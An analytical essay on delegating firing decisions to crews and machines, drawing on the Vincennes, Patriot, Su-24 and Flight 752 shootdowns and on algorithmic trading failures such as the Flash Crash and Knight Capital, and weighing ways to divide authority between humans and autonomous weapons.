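- **Weapons free.** Crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

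Suppose an aircraft appears on radar and does not answer calls. A crew on "tight" may not shoot it down until there is proof that it is hostile, while a crew on "free" may shoot it down unless there is proof that it is friendly. Self-defence applies under all three settings, so even a crew on "hold" can fire at an aircraft it believes is attacking.

US rules in the Persian Gulf in 1988 show how political leaders can delegate the decision to fire to a ship's commander. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark did not fire back. Washington then revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to wait for the first shot. The version in force in the summer of 1988 dated from 23 May, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).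 It let a commander on the scene declare a foreign force hostile if there was no time to ask superiors. Crews normally had to identify an aircraft positively before firing, but not if it showed hostile intent.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Forty-one days later, on 3 July, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Airlines shared the airport with Iran's air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship's radar detected the airliner almost immediately. Seven minutes and five seconds later, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. He had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, and had less than one minute left to decide once the plane was within about ten nautical miles.

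Local instructions made it hard for ships' crews to judge any aircraft harmless. Ships had to label everything that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An earlier order warned that a suicide attack would probably come from a craft behaving normally until the last moment, so normal behaviour offered little reassurance.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers to track many targets at once. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, which the crew had to read as numbers on their own consoles. One operator had also briefly picked up a military code associated with F-14s. The investigators thought the code might have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment set to read signals from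 that distance.

The crew labelled the airliner an F-14. Rogers told his headquarters he would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away, and headquarters agreed but told him to warn it first. Headquarters was relying on the ship's report of an F-14, so its approval did not correct the mistake. The airliner did not answer the warnings. Some went out on a military frequency, and US ships generally did not make clear which aircraft they were warning.

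At 20 miles Rogers held his fire, because the ship had detected none of the radar signals an attacking fighter might emit. Then a crewman began reporting that the plane was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air defence adviser repeated the report without checking his own console. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

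Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, since a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been "pivotal". Rogers held fire at 20 miles and looked for further evidence even though he already believed he was facing an F-14, which gives Crist's view some support. But Rogers testified that altitude was only one piece of information among many, and by nine miles he was also running out of time.

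### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the two crew of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in April. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, they had no role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

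The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, both categories that crews were allowed to shoot at. Operators saw such classifications as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. A television reporter who travelled with one battery said its crew had seen incoming missiles that did not exist, according to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). Britain's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

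Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when people can't examine every target. But during the invasion the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, making nearly a third of its warnings wrong.

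Two safeguards that might have caught the errors were weak. The coded radio signals that identify friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", which the Defense Science Board said was unsurprising after years of exercises. Batteries also lacked a shared picture of the sky, and some had only a weak link to their own battalion headquarters. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also eroded operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

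In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, but nobody was hurt. The US Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft out of 11 targets. The same batteries also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with no damage to coalition forces. The Defense Science Board therefore called the system's missile defence a substantial success, but recommended giving operators more control.

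### Turkey and the Russian Su-24

Turkey adopted its rule in June 2012, after Syrian forces shot down a Turkish reconnaissance jet. The government announced that it would treat any military force approaching from Syria as a threat and a military target. According to Doğru and Güçlüten, it also gave lower levels of command the authority to apply the rule. Turkish forces then shot down a Syrian helicopter in 2013, a Syrian fighter in 2014 and an unidentified drone in October 2015.

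By then Russia had begun bombing in Syria. Russian jets entered Turkish airspace on 3 and 4 October, and Turkey protested but did not shoot. In *Turkey Warned Russia It Would Defend Its Border*, a Turkish official told BuzzFeed News that Turkey had reminded its counterparts what response its rules would trigger.

On 24 November, Turkish radar picked up two aircraft of unknown nationality near the border. Controllers warned them ten times in five minutes to turn south, according to the Turkish Embassy in Washington's *Press Release on Violation of the Turkish Airspace*. Both flew on and spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. One left, and Turkish F-16s shot down the other, a Russian Su-24 bomber. Russia's general staff denied that the bomber had crossed the border, according to Sputnik's *Turkey Accuses Two Russian Su-24 of Violating Airspace in Letter to UN* (2015).

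If the F-16 pilots had waited for the Russian jets to cross before asking Ankara what to do, the jets would probably have left before an answer came. The five minutes of warnings gave commanders more time than that, but the decision still depended on a rule more than three years old. Turkey had written the rule for Syria, a weak neighbour that had just shot down a Turkish aircraft, and kept it in force when Russia, a nuclear power, started flying along the same border.

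### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Expecting retaliation, it placed air defence units around Tehran on their highest alert but left the airspace open to airliners. The military took over approval of departures from the city's main airport. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 received that approval and took off for Kyiv at 6.12 a.m. with 176 people aboard.

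The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) combines times from Iran's inquiry with Canadian intelligence. The missile crew had probably misaligned its equipment by about 105 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from an airport to the south-east seemed to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. At 6.13.56 the operator classified it as a threat, probably a cruise missile. Iran says he tried to report it to his command centre 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. He waited another 20 seconds and fired, then launched a second missile half a minute later, and everyone aboard the airliner died.

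Canada thinks Iran had probably delegated authority to fire to a lower level than usual, but not as far down as this operator. He still needed approval, and he treated silence as permission. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second would cover about 11 kilometres in the 43 seconds between classification and launch, almost the full range of his weapon. If the target had been a cruise missile, he would have lost the chance to stop it by waiting much longer.

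The military had cleared the flight to start its engines 17 minutes before take-off. Four other airliners had left along similar paths in the previous 72 minutes, so the operator's commanders had several chances to notice that his radar was showing them in the wrong positions. In its final report, Iran blamed the misaligned radar and the operator. Canada objected that the report "makes no attempt to answer critical questions", according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). That criticism seems fair, because the operator's mistakes don't explain why his superiors let airliners keep flying past units that expected an attack.

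### Where the errors came from

| Case | Time | Rule | Machine | Operator | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 4 minutes for the captain | Assumed flights from Iran were hostile | Accurate data, poorly displayed | Reported a climb as a descent | Unclear warnings, no reply |
| Patriot, 2003 | About 1 minute for the Tornado | Allowed fire at apparent missiles | Classified aircraft as missiles | Trusted the software | Isolated batteries, failed identification signals |
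| Su-24, 2015 | 5 minutes of warnings, 17 seconds inside | Written for Syrian aircraft | No known fault | Applied the rule | Warnings without effect |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 43 seconds | Required approval, but airspace stayed open | Showed the wrong direction after human misalignment | Fired without approval | Message to command failed |

In the two airliner cases and the Patriot losses, the worst mistake was misidentifying the target. The rules allowed crews to fire at an attacking fighter or missile, and the crews thought they were facing one. Careful limits on when to fire give little protection if someone misidentifies the target.

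The cases differ on whether people or machines are the weaker part. Aegis had the right altitude, but people passed on the wrong one. With Patriot, the software made the first mistake and people failed to correct it. Crowe wanted Aegis to separate vital information from the rest and show it on the main screen, while the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more control over the machine. Both changes would help a person check the machine's findings, but neither would give that person more time.

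Asking a higher level of command helps only if it has information the crew lacks. The headquarters that approved Rogers's plan was relying on his crew's mistaken information. In Tehran, the military had the flight's details on file, so a working communications link might have saved the aircraft.

These cases make delegation look more dangerous than it is, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly decides not to fire on an airliner. The opposite risk is failing to fire in time, as happened on the Stark, whose captain had authority to defend his ship. A stricter rule would probably have saved some of the people in the four cases, but it would also make losses like the Stark's more likely.

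### Why the Su-24 became a crisis

The number of deaths doesn't explain which shootdowns set off a new confrontation between armed forces. The two airliners carried 466 people. Two Russians died after the Su-24 was shot down, a pilot and a marine in the rescue party (Spaulding, 2015, *Russia Security Update*). But no NATO country had shot down a Russian jet in the more than 63 years before then, and Russia responded by imposing economic sanctions and deploying advanced air defence missiles in Syria.

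The difference was that Turkey defended its shot as the correct use of a published policy, while the US and Iran eventually called theirs mistakes. Turkey's defense implied that it would fire again, whereas a government that says it made a mistake can promise to prevent another one. The Patriot losses caused no crisis between the countries involved because they were allies and nobody suspected intent.

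Turkey's leaders then tried to limit the damage. On the day of the shootdown, they briefed NATO's council and wrote to the UN, saying they had "no intention whatsoever to escalate". When Turkey accused a Russian jet of crossing the border again in January 2016, it took the matter to the Security Council in the *Letter dated 15 February 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Turkey* (2016). That June, about seven months after the disputed 17-second crossing, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan sent Russia a letter of regret, and the two countries restored relations.

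The US and Iran were already fighting in 1988, but Iran was exhausted after eight years of war with Iraq and accepted a ceasefire two weeks after losing the airliner. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that President Ronald Reagan expressed regret, although the US also blamed Iran and disciplined no one. In 1996 the US agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

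In 2020, Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit Flight 752, and admitted it only after Canada and others presented evidence. The delay further angered the victims' families and governments. Those governments demanded explanations and compensation, not a military response. President Donald Trump had meanwhile decided not to retaliate for Iran's missile attack on the bases, which had killed no Americans. In this case, the restraint that prevented a wider war had little to do with how Iran handled the shootdown.

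Slower political decisions can still start from the crew's mistakes. Crowe first told the public that Iran Air 655 had been diving and was outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* that the military's inquiry found the plane was climbing inside the corridor. Leaders had time to correct such errors partly because no second shootdown followed while they were learning about the first.

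### Midnight Hammer and the scripted strike

Burak Oktenli's commentary for RUSI proposes a different way to keep human judgement out of the last few seconds. He models it on Operation Midnight Hammer, the US attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers flew from Missouri while others headed across the Pacific as decoys. In about 25 minutes, the seven bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

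Planners had decided beforehand whether to attack Fordow, which weapon to use and how many to drop, so the lead pilot did not have to. Engineers had also spent years developing and testing the bomb for deeply buried targets. Oktenli contrasts this with Epic Fury, the much larger campaign nine months later, in which he thinks the pace of targeting left no time to check old data.

He says Midnight Hammer was mostly a scripted strike and not pre-delegation in the strict sense. In a scripted strike, planners choose the target and the weapon, and the crew carries out the plan. With pre-delegation, someone on the spot decides whether the stated conditions apply. Rogers had to make that judgement about an aircraft nobody had planned for, while the B-2 pilots already knew their targets. In both arrangements, people exercise important judgement before the operation begins.

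Oktenli answers two objections. The first is that Midnight Hammer was easier because it had a few fixed targets that the US had watched for years. He accepts this but replies that Minab went wrong because no step required anyone to check whether old data was still accurate, not because the target was hard to find. The second is that few operations can follow a script. He accepts this too, and asks only that every operation include a point at which someone approves the use of force and checks the data behind it, and that this point be open to later inspection.

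His narrower proposal is sensible, but the contrast between the two campaigns is too simple. Planners had chosen Epic Fury's first-day targets before the war began, so the Minab strike also followed a decision made in advance. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which a B-2 carried out as planned, did too. Deciding early gives people time to check the decision, but it doesn't ensure that they do. The absence of "recorded governance failures" in one operation, whose attack phase lasted under an hour, is weak evidence for a general model.

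The model also suits attack better than defence. The US chose the night of Midnight Hammer, but an air defence crew can't plan when an unknown aircraft will arrive. The crew can still check its equipment and its links to headquarters beforehand, and its commanders can tell it which airliners to expect. By Canada's estimate, the unit that shot down Flight 752 had been operating for about six hours, so there was time for someone to notice that its radar was pointing the wrong way.

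## Does algorithmic trading show that machines can execute while humans set strategy?

Financial firms delegate trading decisions to software every day. People set the rules in advance, and the software trades within them far faster than anyone could approve each trade. This usually works, but in the Flash Crash of 2010 and at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, the people who had set the rules could not correct the software in time. Markets had safeguards that limited the damage, but armed forces mostly lack them.

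### Who decides what in a market

The managers of a pension fund choose what to hold, how much risk to take and how much they can afford to lose. Suppose they decide to sell a million shares. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so a trader gives the order to an execution algorithm, which splits it into small orders and sends them out over several hours. The trader sets the algorithm's parameters, such as a minimum price or a deadline. In military terms, choosing what to hold is roughly strategic, spreading the sale over several hours is operational, and each trade is tactical.

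High-frequency traders use algorithms to buy and sell on their own account, and they rarely hold anything for long. A computer can complete a trade in about 300 microseconds, fast enough for more than 1,000 trades in the blink of an eye, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by the legal scholar Scopino (2015). Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2019), which regulates US futures markets, found that the share of trading with automated systems on both sides had grown over six years. Firms probably would not keep automating if the software usually lost them money.

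Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, compares this arrangement to future war. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined swarms of drones fighting while humans watched like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general guidance but not intervene in real time. This resembles the hyperwar thesis, in which humans provide broad inputs and machines do the rest.

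Scharre uses finance mainly as a warning. He fears a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other and escalate before people can control them. He made the same argument in *Foreign Policy* (2018), and his book *Army of None* has a chapter on trading. According to a review by AI and Faith, he chose the comparison because both fields involve fast contests between adversaries in complex, uncontrolled settings. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law extends the warning to AI decision support systems.

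### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary.

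Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. Many of them trade the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2.30 p.m., buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2.32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed the seller was Waddell & Reed.

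The firm could have used a broker, entered orders by hand, or used an algorithm based on price, time or volume. For an earlier sale of at least this size, it had combined manual trading with algorithms based on all three, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used one algorithm, with a target of selling at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm, but Waddell & Reed set the parameters, according to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post. The sale took about 20 minutes.

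In a calm market, the 9 per cent rule is reasonable because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, high-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, then began selling them to reduce their own risk. Volume rose, so the fund's algorithm sold faster.

The traders were soon passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2.45.13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 9 per cent of trading volume, the fund would have to sell roughly another 2,400 contracts in response, 12 times as many as those traders had just added.

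By then, waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million. At 2.45.28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard takes effect when a chain of orders would move the price outside a set range. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2.45.33, the price steadied and then began to rise.

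The five-second halt was too short for people to rethink their strategy. It probably helped by interrupting the cycle of selling while new buy orders arrived. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said its safeguards had worked as designed. The company had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim.

Prices of some individual shares kept falling. Many trading firms' systems were set to pause automatically after a large price move so that staff could check what was happening, and many of them paused together at about 2.45. Staff had to work out whether the prices were data errors, whether exchanges might later cancel their trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only a few shares.

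Many firms withdrew altogether. With so few real buyers left, some orders were matched with placeholder quotes that dealers post far from the market price, and a few shares sold for a penny. Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but together the pauses removed buyers when sellers most needed them. The exchange's halt avoided this problem because it stopped all E-mini traders at the same time.

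### How much did one sale explain?

The size of the sale can't be the whole explanation for the fall in price, and the regulators' account allows for other causes. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45, when the price hit its low, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so afterwards, mostly while prices were recovering.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini trades by account over four days. They found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they were unlikely to absorb a sale of 75,000. This broadly supports the regulators' account, but it means the market could crash without the high-frequency algorithms malfunctioning.

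Other researchers emphasise the links between markets. Normally, when futures become cheap relative to the matching shares, some traders buy the futures and sell the shares, which spreads the selling pressure across both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another study called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that this trade broke down and left the fund dependent on buyers in a single market. The CFA Institute's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* links the most extreme price moves to the way trading was split among many venues.

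The data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders for immediate sale at the best available price, which would make it a less aggressive seller, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders were for immediate sale at that price. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake sell orders that day, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

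Kyle and Obizhaeva compared the price falls in several crashes with what the size of the sales would predict. The 2010 fall was somewhat larger than predicted, and they suggest that selling too quickly may have made it worse. If so, the fund's staff reasonably chose to reduce risk but set a poor pace for the sales. Besides a good strategy, they needed an execution rule that would still make sense in a market they hadn't expected.

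Similarly, Scharre notes that a military commander can tell people to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. A human trader told to sell 75,000 contracts without wrecking the price would probably have slowed down as buyers disappeared, but the algorithm had no instruction to do so.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's failure began inside the firm, which accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that in late July 2012 a technician failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges, and that Knight did not require a second person to check the work. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

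The missed server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once they added up to the full amount. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept this count, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, customers' orders switched Power Peg on again, and the server kept sending small orders long after it had filled the original ones.

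Knight had an early chance to catch the fault. From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to any system that could block orders. The monitoring tool didn't show limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

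Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. It also paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013) and merged with another trading firm the year after the fault.

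Knight's staff had 45 minutes to intervene, far longer than a person needs to press a button. They knew early on that something was wrong, but they didn't know what it was and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The mutual fund in 2010 also had 13 minutes between starting its sale and the market's lowest point.

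Human reaction time therefore explains only part of these failures. People couldn't have stepped in during the fastest 15 seconds of the Flash Crash, but they had time to stop the fund's sale or Knight's servers. To do so, they would have had to recognise the problem sooner and be ready to stop the system before they understood what was wrong. Crews who shot down airliners by mistake also had some time to decide, but they relied on a wrong picture of the situation.

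### What regulators and exchanges did about it

Circuit breakers pause trading when prices move too far. The US introduced market-wide breakers after the 1987 crash, but their thresholds were too high to trigger a pause on 6 May 2010. The SEC soon added breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 separate halts made it difficult to price investment funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

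**Pre-trade limits** stop a bad order before it reaches the market. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* lists several, including a maximum order size, a credit limit and a ban on orders priced far from the current price. The CFTC also mentions kill switches, which shut down a trader's system, and controls that cancel a trader's orders when the connection fails.

In November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have such limits. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm met the rule, but they did not consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders. Knight's failure led to the SEC's first enforcement case under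 the rule.

Cancelling trades undoes some of the damage. After the market closed on 6 May 2010, exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2.40 p.m. An investor who had sold at 59 per cent below the 2.40 p.m. price had to accept the loss. After Knight's failure, exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of shares, so the firm bore most of its losses.

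### Where the comparison with war fails

| Safeguard in markets | What it depends on | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Halting trading for everyone | An exchange with power over all traders | No one can reliably stop both sides at once |
| Limits before each order | A firm's control of its own systems | A force can limit its own weapons |
| Kill switch | A working connection | The enemy may jam or destroy it |
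| Cancelling trades | Full records and authority to reverse them | Deaths are permanent |

The most important difference between markets and war is that markets have a shared authority that can halt trading. Scharre argues that war has no good equivalent of this circuit breaker, because there is no way to call a timeout. Governments can agree to a ceasefire, but the one in the 2026 Iran war took weeks to reach and didn't last.

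Pausing alone is worse for a military force than it was for trading firms in 2010. A firm that stops trading misses some business and may be stuck with shares it can't sell, but an air defence unit that stops for five minutes may let an attack through. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes borrowing the circuit breaker for military AI. A force could build one into its own systems, but it couldn't rely on the enemy to stop at the same moment.

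Markets also produce far more data than wars do, and much of the data from wars is unreliable. A firm can test an algorithm on years of recorded trades, and investigators could reconstruct the Flash Crash second by second. Some kinds of deception that are illegal in markets are also legal in war. Sarao broke the law by placing orders he didn't intend to carry out, but an army may lawfully set up dummy tanks to mislead an enemy's targeting software.

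Traders compete under common rules, and nearly all of them benefit if the market stays open. Enemies may share an interest in avoiding a wider war, but each also tries to make the other's systems fail. Software that performs well against rival traders may therefore do much worse against an opponent studying its weaknesses.

War could be easier to supervise than trading in one respect. An exchange completes a trade almost instantly, but a drone may fly for several minutes before it strikes, and an operator with a working link could call it back. Such delays help much less in cyberwarfare. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, summarises him as saying that cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed, while logistics slow physical war.

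### What still transfers

Armed forces can learn most directly from Knight's mistakes, because they can check their own systems without the enemy's cooperation. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. A military version could compare weapons fired with targets approved and stop firing if the numbers didn't match. Someone on duty would also need clear authority to shut the system down without first finding the cause.

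The Flash Crash also shows that activity can be a misleading measure of success. The fund's algorithm treated high trading volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, but much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands. A targeting system that speeds up when it finds more targets could make a similar mistake if many of them are decoys or duplicate reports of one launcher from several sensors.

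But limits on each side's own systems would not necessarily prevent a flash war. High-frequency traders as a group kept their holdings within their usual limit of 3,000 to 4,000 contracts throughout the crash, and the market still fell. Similarly, two forces could each follow their own rules for returning fire and still escalate, if every response gave the other side grounds for a larger one.

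## Should machines decide engagements while humans keep the higher levels?

Proposals to let machines decide engagements differ mainly in how they limit the machine's authority. They may limit it by level of war, kind of task, place and period, or a commander's stated purpose. Two examples show why the choice matters. In the first, eight missiles are flying low towards a destroyer, and the crew has about 90 seconds before they hit. In the second, a drone over a city finds a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher. The truck is parked on a residential street and could drive off within ten minutes.

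### Four ways to divide authority

The simplest idea is to divide authority by level, so that people decide a war's aims and plan its campaigns while machines decide each engagement. Amir Husain, who co-wrote the hyperwar thesis, came close to this in 2017 when he left intent and the choice to start hostilities to humans. According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2026 that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, provided people are confident it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Neither man has offered a detailed rule. A strict division by level would treat the missiles and the truck alike, because both decisions are tactical.

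One way to divide authority between humans and machines is by task. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, makes it easier to field machines that defend ships and bases against missiles than machines that attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross went further in 2021, asking governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. Those limits would allow a machine to shoot down a missile over the sea but not to attack a truck on a residential street.

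If decisions are divided by place and time, a commander might authorise a machine to attack radars inside a 20-kilometre square for two hours. Israel's Harpy drone similarly circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. The Red Cross also supports limits of this kind, and Directive 3000.09 requires US weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask the operator. The commander can study the area beforehand, but that information soon goes out of date, because a road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by two o'clock.

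The proposal that gives machines the most authority would extend mission command to them. In mission command, a senior officer states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A machine might receive the order "protect this convoy until dark" with no list of targets. Because it would plan as well as shoot, it could also make decisions at the operational level. Husain and John Allen's vision of hyperwar is similar. James Johnson, the critic of automated OODA loops, reports that writers in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, expect machines to replace human observation, judgement and action. These writers are not stating Chinese policy.

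| Authority divided by | Missiles approaching the destroyer | Suspected launcher in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Machine fires | Machine decides whether to fire |
| Task | Machine fires under supervision | A person decides |
| Place and time | Machine fires within a set distance of the ship while the crew has it switched on | Machine may fire only if a commander has authorised attacks on launchers in that district at that hour |
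| Stated purpose | Machine chooses how to protect the ship, for example by jamming or firing | Machine decides whether destroying the truck serves the mission |

All four would let the machine fire at the missiles, so success in missile defence is not evidence for one over the others. They disagree about the truck. In that case, ten minutes may be long enough for a person to look at the pictures and ask questions.

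### The case for letting machines fire

People are too slow for some kinds of defence. Suppose an officer on the destroyer needs ten seconds to approve each shot. The eighth approval comes after 80 seconds, when the last missile is ten seconds away and probably too close to stop. If the missiles fly three times as fast, they arrive in 30 seconds and the officer can approve only three shots. Requiring approval for every shot therefore makes it easier to carry out a saturation attack, in which the attacker sends more missiles than the defence can handle at once.

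The officer could also approve firing on the whole salvo at once. Under Directive 3000.09, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and a weapon that engages only that group counts as semi-autonomous. Eight missiles already on the radar seem to fit the definition. A large salvo therefore doesn't always require a machine that selects its own targets. Such a machine is more necessary when missiles appear from several directions, or when a second group arrives while the officer is still judging the first.

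Supporters can also argue that delegation keeps human judgement for the decisions that need it most. Boyd, quoted by Johnson, wrote that the "faster rhythm of the lower levels" has to work within the slower rhythm of the higher ones. Johnson lists questions that he thinks AI handles badly, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a country should seek peace, and these are mostly strategic. But the sailors watching the radar don't make those decisions, so relieving them gives a president no extra time to think.

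A decision's level is also a poor guide to how much judgement it needs. To decide about the truck, someone may need to know who lives nearby, whether ceasefire talks are under way and whether the enemy uses dummy launchers. Johnson accepts that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgement is precise and fairly predictable. The decision about the missiles comes much closer to that than the decision about the truck, though both are tactical.

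### Johnson's objection

Johnson argues that restricting automation to the tactical level would do little to contain its strategic effects, partly because small events can spread. The sociologist Charles Perrow found that accidents are hardest to control in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that each step triggers the next with little time to intervene. Johnson expects linked machine learning systems to behave like this. For example, a ship's software might mistake a patrol boat for an attacker and sink it, and an automated battery on the coast might fire back. A president could then learn of both at the same time, with a battle already under way.

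Johnson also doubts that people at the higher levels would judge independently of the machine. People under stress tend to defer to software, which has already selected what they see. He cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a system has power over people if it selects their information without disclosing what it left out. A president deciding whether to retaliate for an attack might see only the radar track that software had labelled hostile, and so make a decision the software had already shaped.

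Johnson's remaining concern is the chain of command. Mission command needs information to flow both ways, with generals explaining their purpose and junior leaders reporting what they see. Johnson fears that junior leaders would have to judge their software's reliability during a fight, and might reconfigure it without permission in ways that contradict political aims. Generals with detailed live data might take over junior leaders' decisions, leaving them without the practice they would need if communications failed. Fewer people might also be able to stop a mistake. Johnson's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a satellite warning of US missiles was a false alarm.

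These reasons to expect trouble come mostly from theories about complex systems. Johnson's main example of a failure in combat is the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a US Navy jet, which did not set off a wider conflict. He also treats the combined effect of overburdened junior leaders and interfering generals as an open question.

The best reply is that human tactical decisions have strategic effects too. People decided to shoot down Iran Air 655 and the Russian Su-24. A critic who wants people to keep these decisions has to show that machines would make more mistakes or worse ones. Refusing to delegate can also have strategic effects. If the destroyer sinks with 300 sailors because an officer couldn't approve shots quickly enough, a wider war becomes more likely than if a machine had destroyed the missiles.

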